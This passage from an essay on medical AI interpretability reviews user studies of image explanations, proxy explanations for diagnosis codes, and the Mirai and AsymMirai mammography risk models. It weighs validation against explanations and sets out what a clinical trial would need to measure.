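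*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared Grad-CAM, which draws post-hoc heat maps for an ordinary network, with the interpretable models BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges comparisons with training photographs into a decision tree. The study ran 19 experiments with 50 online workers each. On average, the workers' knowledge of machine learning was between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

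In the first task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that nobody could rely on their own knowledge of birds. The table shows how often participants believed the prediction:

| Explanation | Believed when right (%) | Believed when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 |
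| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 |

BagNet and ProtoPNet helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones better than Grad-CAM did, but not reliably enough for people to act on their judgements. For example, if a ProtoPNet classifies 90 of 100 birds correctly, a user who believes its predictions at the rates in the table would accept about 66 of the 90 correct predictions and reject about 5 of the 10 wrong ones. That makes about 71 correct judgements, compared with 90 for a user who accepts every prediction without looking at the explanations.

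Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong predictions. But no group saw predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much of that trust came from the explanations. They reply that such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. That is true, but people without such a basis might also accept 60% of a computer's predictions.

In the second task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the model had classified the bird correctly, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, they did so 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet, the only two methods tested in that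 case. Grad-CAM therefore helped most when the model was right and users could have simply accepted its answer.

BagNet's result shows that a faithful explanation can be hard to read. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four species the model had chosen. BagNet chooses the species whose heat map has the most evidence, so participants only had to find that map. They answered correctly 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps for the leading species look too similar for people to tell apart.

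People's ratings of how similar parts of photographs look were almost uncorrelated with ProtoTree's ratings (correlation 0.06). The participants did understand decision trees, since they scored 86.5% on questions about a simple one.

*HIVE* simplified the explanations it showed users, which may have put the prototype models at a disadvantage. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the models' similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, although many such models don't classify that way. It also considers fine-grained ratings of vague ideas such as similarity unreliable. *HIVE* simplified the explanations because participants in its pilot studies found the full versions too complicated. A ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with their source photographs, heat maps, scores and weights, and the full ProtoTree has 511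 decision points. The objection is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't show that users would do better with the full explanations.

Participants still wanted explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. On average, they required 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. They gave these answers after a task in which the explanations had often failed to help them, so people's preference for explanations is poor evidence that explanations improve decisions.

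### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Radiologists know what disease looks like, so they may use heat maps better than online workers do. One common test compares a heat map with a radiologist's outline of the abnormality. The score is often *intersection over union*, the area both cover divided by the area either covers. If the outline covers 400 pixels, the map covers 600 and they share 250, the score is 250/(400 + 600 − 250), or 0.33.

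In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared several heat-map methods with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays and found that the maps located abnormalities less accurately than radiologists did. This is a good reason not to use these maps to find lesions. It is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful, because if a network relied on the word "portable" printed on an X-ray, a faithful map would highlight that word instead of the lung.

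Overlap may not predict how people respond to a map either. Kim and colleagues used three measures, including intersection over union, to score how well their Grad-CAM maps located the object. The correlation between these scores and participants' confidence in the prediction was close to zero.

### Explaining diagnosis codes

American hospitals label each patient's stay with standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) tried to explain DR-CAML, a neural network that reads a discharge summary and predicts which of 8,922 codes apply. For each code, they trained a word-count model, or *proxy*, to imitate the network's output without showing it the true codes. The explanation is the four-word phrase with the highest average weight in the proxy, plus the five words on either side.

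Wood-Doughty and colleagues measured faithfulness by how closely the proxy's outputs matched the network's on new summaries. The two sets of outputs had a correlation of 0.79, and the proxy predicted which codes the network would assign with an average AUC of 0.98. But when the researchers turned the proxy's scores into yes-or-no decisions, its F1 score was only 0.42 over all codes together. F1 balances missed codes against wrongly assigned ones, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers call the proxy quite faithful and attribute part of the low F1 score to outputs that aren't scaled as probabilities.

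As in Rudin's reoffending example, matching outputs doesn't show that the two models use the same evidence. The proxy might assign a code for diabetes because of the word "insulin" when the network relied on "glucose". Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that the two models agree on a case before using the proxy to explain it. This would catch some failures, but not this one. Deleting "insulin" from the summary and running the network again would test this more directly.

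They also consider using the proxy instead of the network, which would make the explanations faithful by design. Against the true codes, the proxy's average AUC was 0.901, compared with 0.906 for the network. The gap was larger among the top few codes, which are the ones a hospital mostly needs to be right. Of the eight codes each model ranked highest, about 5.6 were correct for the network and 3.9 for the proxy.

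To assess plausibility, Wood-Doughty and colleagues used one clinician's ratings of other models' explanations from an earlier study. They trained a classifier on these ratings to predict whether the clinician would have found a new explanation informative. The classifier labeled 65 of the proxy's 99 explanations informative, compared with 48 of those from DR-CAML's attention weights. But it matched the clinician's ratings only 67.2% of the time, and a classifier that always answered "not informative" would have matched them about 58% of the time. When the researchers allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges for the two methods overlapped. No clinician rated the proxy's explanations, and nobody tested whether they helped anyone assign codes correctly.

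### Mirai and AsymMirai on the same patients

In *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (2021), Yala, Mikhael and colleagues trained a model called Mirai on mammograms from 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. On 7,005 other patients from the same hospital, its five-year AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.62 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard model based on factors such as age, family history and hormones.

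Mirai and its interpretable counterpart, AsymMirai, were compared on patients from Emory, in Atlanta. Mirai's lead of 0.05 in AUC was measured on 16,314 of them at one year and 5,419 at five years. The larger total of 81,824 patients includes those whose scans trained AsymMirai. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, given the study's significance tests. *AsymMirai* notes that the two models' confidence intervals overlap, but this is weak evidence against a real difference because both models scored the same women. AsymMirai also had the advantage of training on Emory patients, so the gap might be wider at a hospital new to both models.

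The gap varies between groups of patients. These are the AUCs for cancer within three years:

| Patients | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 50 to 70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Over 70 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| African American | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| White | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Mirai and AsymMirai are both less accurate for African American patients. The researchers attribute AsymMirai's disparity to the front end it took from Mirai, whose training data included few African American patients. AsymMirai's readable part doesn't reveal this disparity, which the researchers found by calculating accuracy separately for each group.

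Before building AsymMirai, the researchers tested the black-box model Mirai by replacing the images of one breast with mirrored copies of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted low risk, even when the scan showed a lesion that needed treatment. This is good evidence that Mirai relies on differences between the breasts, although perfectly symmetrical breasts are unlike anything in its training data. AsymMirai uses only those differences. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with Mirai's, so they account for about half the variation in Mirai's scores (0.7² ≈ 0.5), and AsymMirai's heat map would be an incomplete explanation of a Mirai score.

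AsymMirai's main practical advantage is that a radiologist can sometimes see that a score is wrong. It draws a red box around the area where the breasts differ most. The paper shows scans from three women who stayed free of cancer but received moderate or high scores from AsymMirai. In one scan, an implant was missing from a single view, another scan was badly positioned, and the third showed harmless calcium deposits. Mirai ranked the woman with the implant as low risk but gave the other two high scores, without showing what caused them. These are selected examples, and the study didn't test how often radiologists would recognise such mistakes or wrongly dismiss a correct warning.

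Another reason to be cautious about AsymMirai's AUC of 0.92 for women whose red box stayed in the same place is that only five of the 549 women in the wider group with stable boxes developed cancer. A stable box mostly identified women whose breasts hadn't changed and whose risk was very low, although the researchers had expected it to reveal tissue that was becoming cancerous.

### Relying on validation

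Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often has to rely on treatments without knowing how they work, and that doctors should judge a model mainly by its tested accuracy and reliability. On this view, an explanation does harm if it makes a doctor more confident but not more accurate. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also prefer thorough validation to the "false hope" of explanations. The bird study supports their worry, since people believed most of the wrong predictions they saw.

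Mirai has had more validation than most medical models. *Multi-Institutional Validation of a Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* (Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of it at seven hospitals in five countries. The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* gives the results for 62,185 patients. Mirai's C-index, a version of AUC that accounts for when each cancer appeared, ranged from 0.75 to 0.84.

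In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) used Mirai without any explanation of its scores at an American hospital with many uninsured patients. Mirai scored 4,145 women's mammograms as they came in and flagged 525 as high risk. On certain days, the hospital offered flagged women an immediate reading by a radiologist, and further scans the same day if needed. Flagged women with cancer who accepted the offer waited an average of 9.5 days for a biopsy, compared with 73.8 days for those flagged on other days. The comparison included only six cancers in the first group and ten in the second.

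Radiologists read every scan, so a mistake by Mirai did limited harm here. Of the 25 women whose cancers they found, Mirai had flagged 17, and the other eight had the usual wait. An unexplained black box is probably easiest to justify in this kind of medical use. If the hospital had sent unflagged women home without a reading, the same eight mistakes could have delayed treatment by a year or more.

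Chung and colleagues withheld image-level explanations to avoid biasing the radiologists, but even a score alone may influence the people who see it. Radiologists asked for more scans for 31.0% of the women in the fast-track group, compared with 21.5% of flagged women on other days. The researchers suggest that the radiologists may have been more cautious because they knew a woman was at high risk and because she was still in the building.

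The comparison with aspirin is imperfect because a mammogram, unlike a tablet, varies with the machine that took it and the person who positioned the patient. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a C-index of only 0.63 for Mexican women, well below the lowest figure from the seven hospitals. It was 0.55 on one make of scanner, hardly better than guessing, although the sample was too small to establish a difference between scanners. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes an independent American comparison in which Mirai's five-year AUC was 0.67 and Tyrer-Cuzick's was 0.61. That margin is less than half the one Mirai had at the hospital where Yala's group developed it.

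A validation study can also include the wrong patients. Mirai's earlier five-year AUC at Emory was 0.76, but that test included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order when they already suspect a problem. *AsymMirai* excluded them, and Mirai's AUC fell to 0.71, a drop as large as the gap between Mirai and the AsymMirai model.

Shortcuts are a further problem because a model that relies on one can do well on any test data that contain it. Yala and colleagues checked whether Mirai might be using the mammography machine as a shortcut. They trained the model with a penalty for keeping information about the machine and compared it with a version trained without the penalty. Using only the risk scores, a classifier could identify the machine with an AUC of 0.76 for the version without the penalty and 0.50, equivalent to chance, for the version with it. This check didn't require a heat map, but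 the researchers had to suspect the machine beforehand.

Explanations won't necessarily find the shortcuts that validation misses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that heat maps didn't reliably reveal shortcuts that the tester hadn't anticipated. Most of the problems with Mirai were found by testing it on different patients or calculating results for a subgroup, and both methods work on any model. Explanations seem more likely to be useful for single cases, such as a badly positioned scan. A validation study can show that 5% of a model's scores are badly wrong, but a radiologist still won't know whether a particular patient's score is one of them.

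Which black box is most accurate also changes over time. AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 10-year breast cancer risk* reports that a newer model from the Karolinska Institute had an AUC of 0.70 for invasive cancers at Emory, compared with 0.63 for Mirai. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mirai, which was built to predict risk over five years, while the new model predicts it over ten. A hospital that gives up interpretability for accuracy should still expect to repeat the comparison and the validation every few years.

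### Three more cancers

A hypothetical screening programme shows how accuracy and explanations could trade off. Of its 10,000 scans, 100 show cancer. A black box finds 88 of these cancers and an interpretable model finds 85, so the black box is 3 percentage points more sensitive.

Suppose the black box misses 12 of 100 cancers, the interpretable model misses 15, and a radiologist also reads every scan. Without an explanation, she finds a quarter of the cancers the model misses. With the black box, she finds 3 of the 12 missed cancers, which brings the total found to 91. To reach the same total with the interpretable model, she would have to find 6 of the 15 it missed, so its explanations would have to raise her success rate on missed cancers from 25% to 40%.

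The explanations could also mislead her. If they persuade her to dismiss four of the 85 cancers that the interpretable model found, she needs to catch 10 of the 15 it missed to reach a total of 91. If the black box has a tested explanation that helps her find one more of the cancers it missed, she needs to reach 92 with the interpretable model to match it.

Explanations may be more useful for false alarms, which is what all three mistakes exposed by AsymMirai's red boxes were. Suppose both models wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 healthy women. If the interpretable model's explanations let the radiologist safely dismiss a fifth of those alarms, 198 fewer women return for unnecessary scans. If the explanations helped only with false alarms, the hospital would have to weigh finding two or three more cancers against 198 more unnecessary recalls. Tests of accuracy and faithfulness can't settle that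 choice.

### What a trial would have to measure

The radiologist's success rate with each kind of help matters in this example, but neither the bird study nor the Mirai studies measured it. A trial would need to compare radiologists who work alone, those who see a black box's score, those who see the score and a tested explanation, and those who use an interpretable model. Another group could see convincing but false explanations on old scans whose outcomes are known. If this group did as well as the one with faithful explanations, faithfulness wouldn't be what was helping the radiologists.

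The trial should count separately how often readers overrule the model when it is wrong and when it is right, because overall accuracy can hide the fact that an explanation makes people reject good and bad advice equally often. The trial should also record reading time, since participants in the bird study took an average of 13.6 minutes with ProtoPNet and 6.9 with Grad-CAM.

Researchers would have to follow the patients long enough to find the cancers that everyone missed. Chung and colleagues counted only cancers found through screening, so the 17 out of 25 that Mirai flagged may overstate its sensitivity. Some scans should come from machines and hospitals absent from both models' training data, because explanations may be most valuable when a model starts failing in unfamiliar conditions.

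To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 88% sensitivity, such a trial would need about 2,000 cancers in each of two separate groups, or roughly 200,000 scans per group if one in 100 shows cancer. It would need considerably fewer scans if the same radiologists read the same scans with each kind of help, as long as they waited long enough between readings to forget the cases. Adding extra scans that show cancer would reduce the number further, but radiologists who notice that cancer is unusually common may flag more scans than they would at work.
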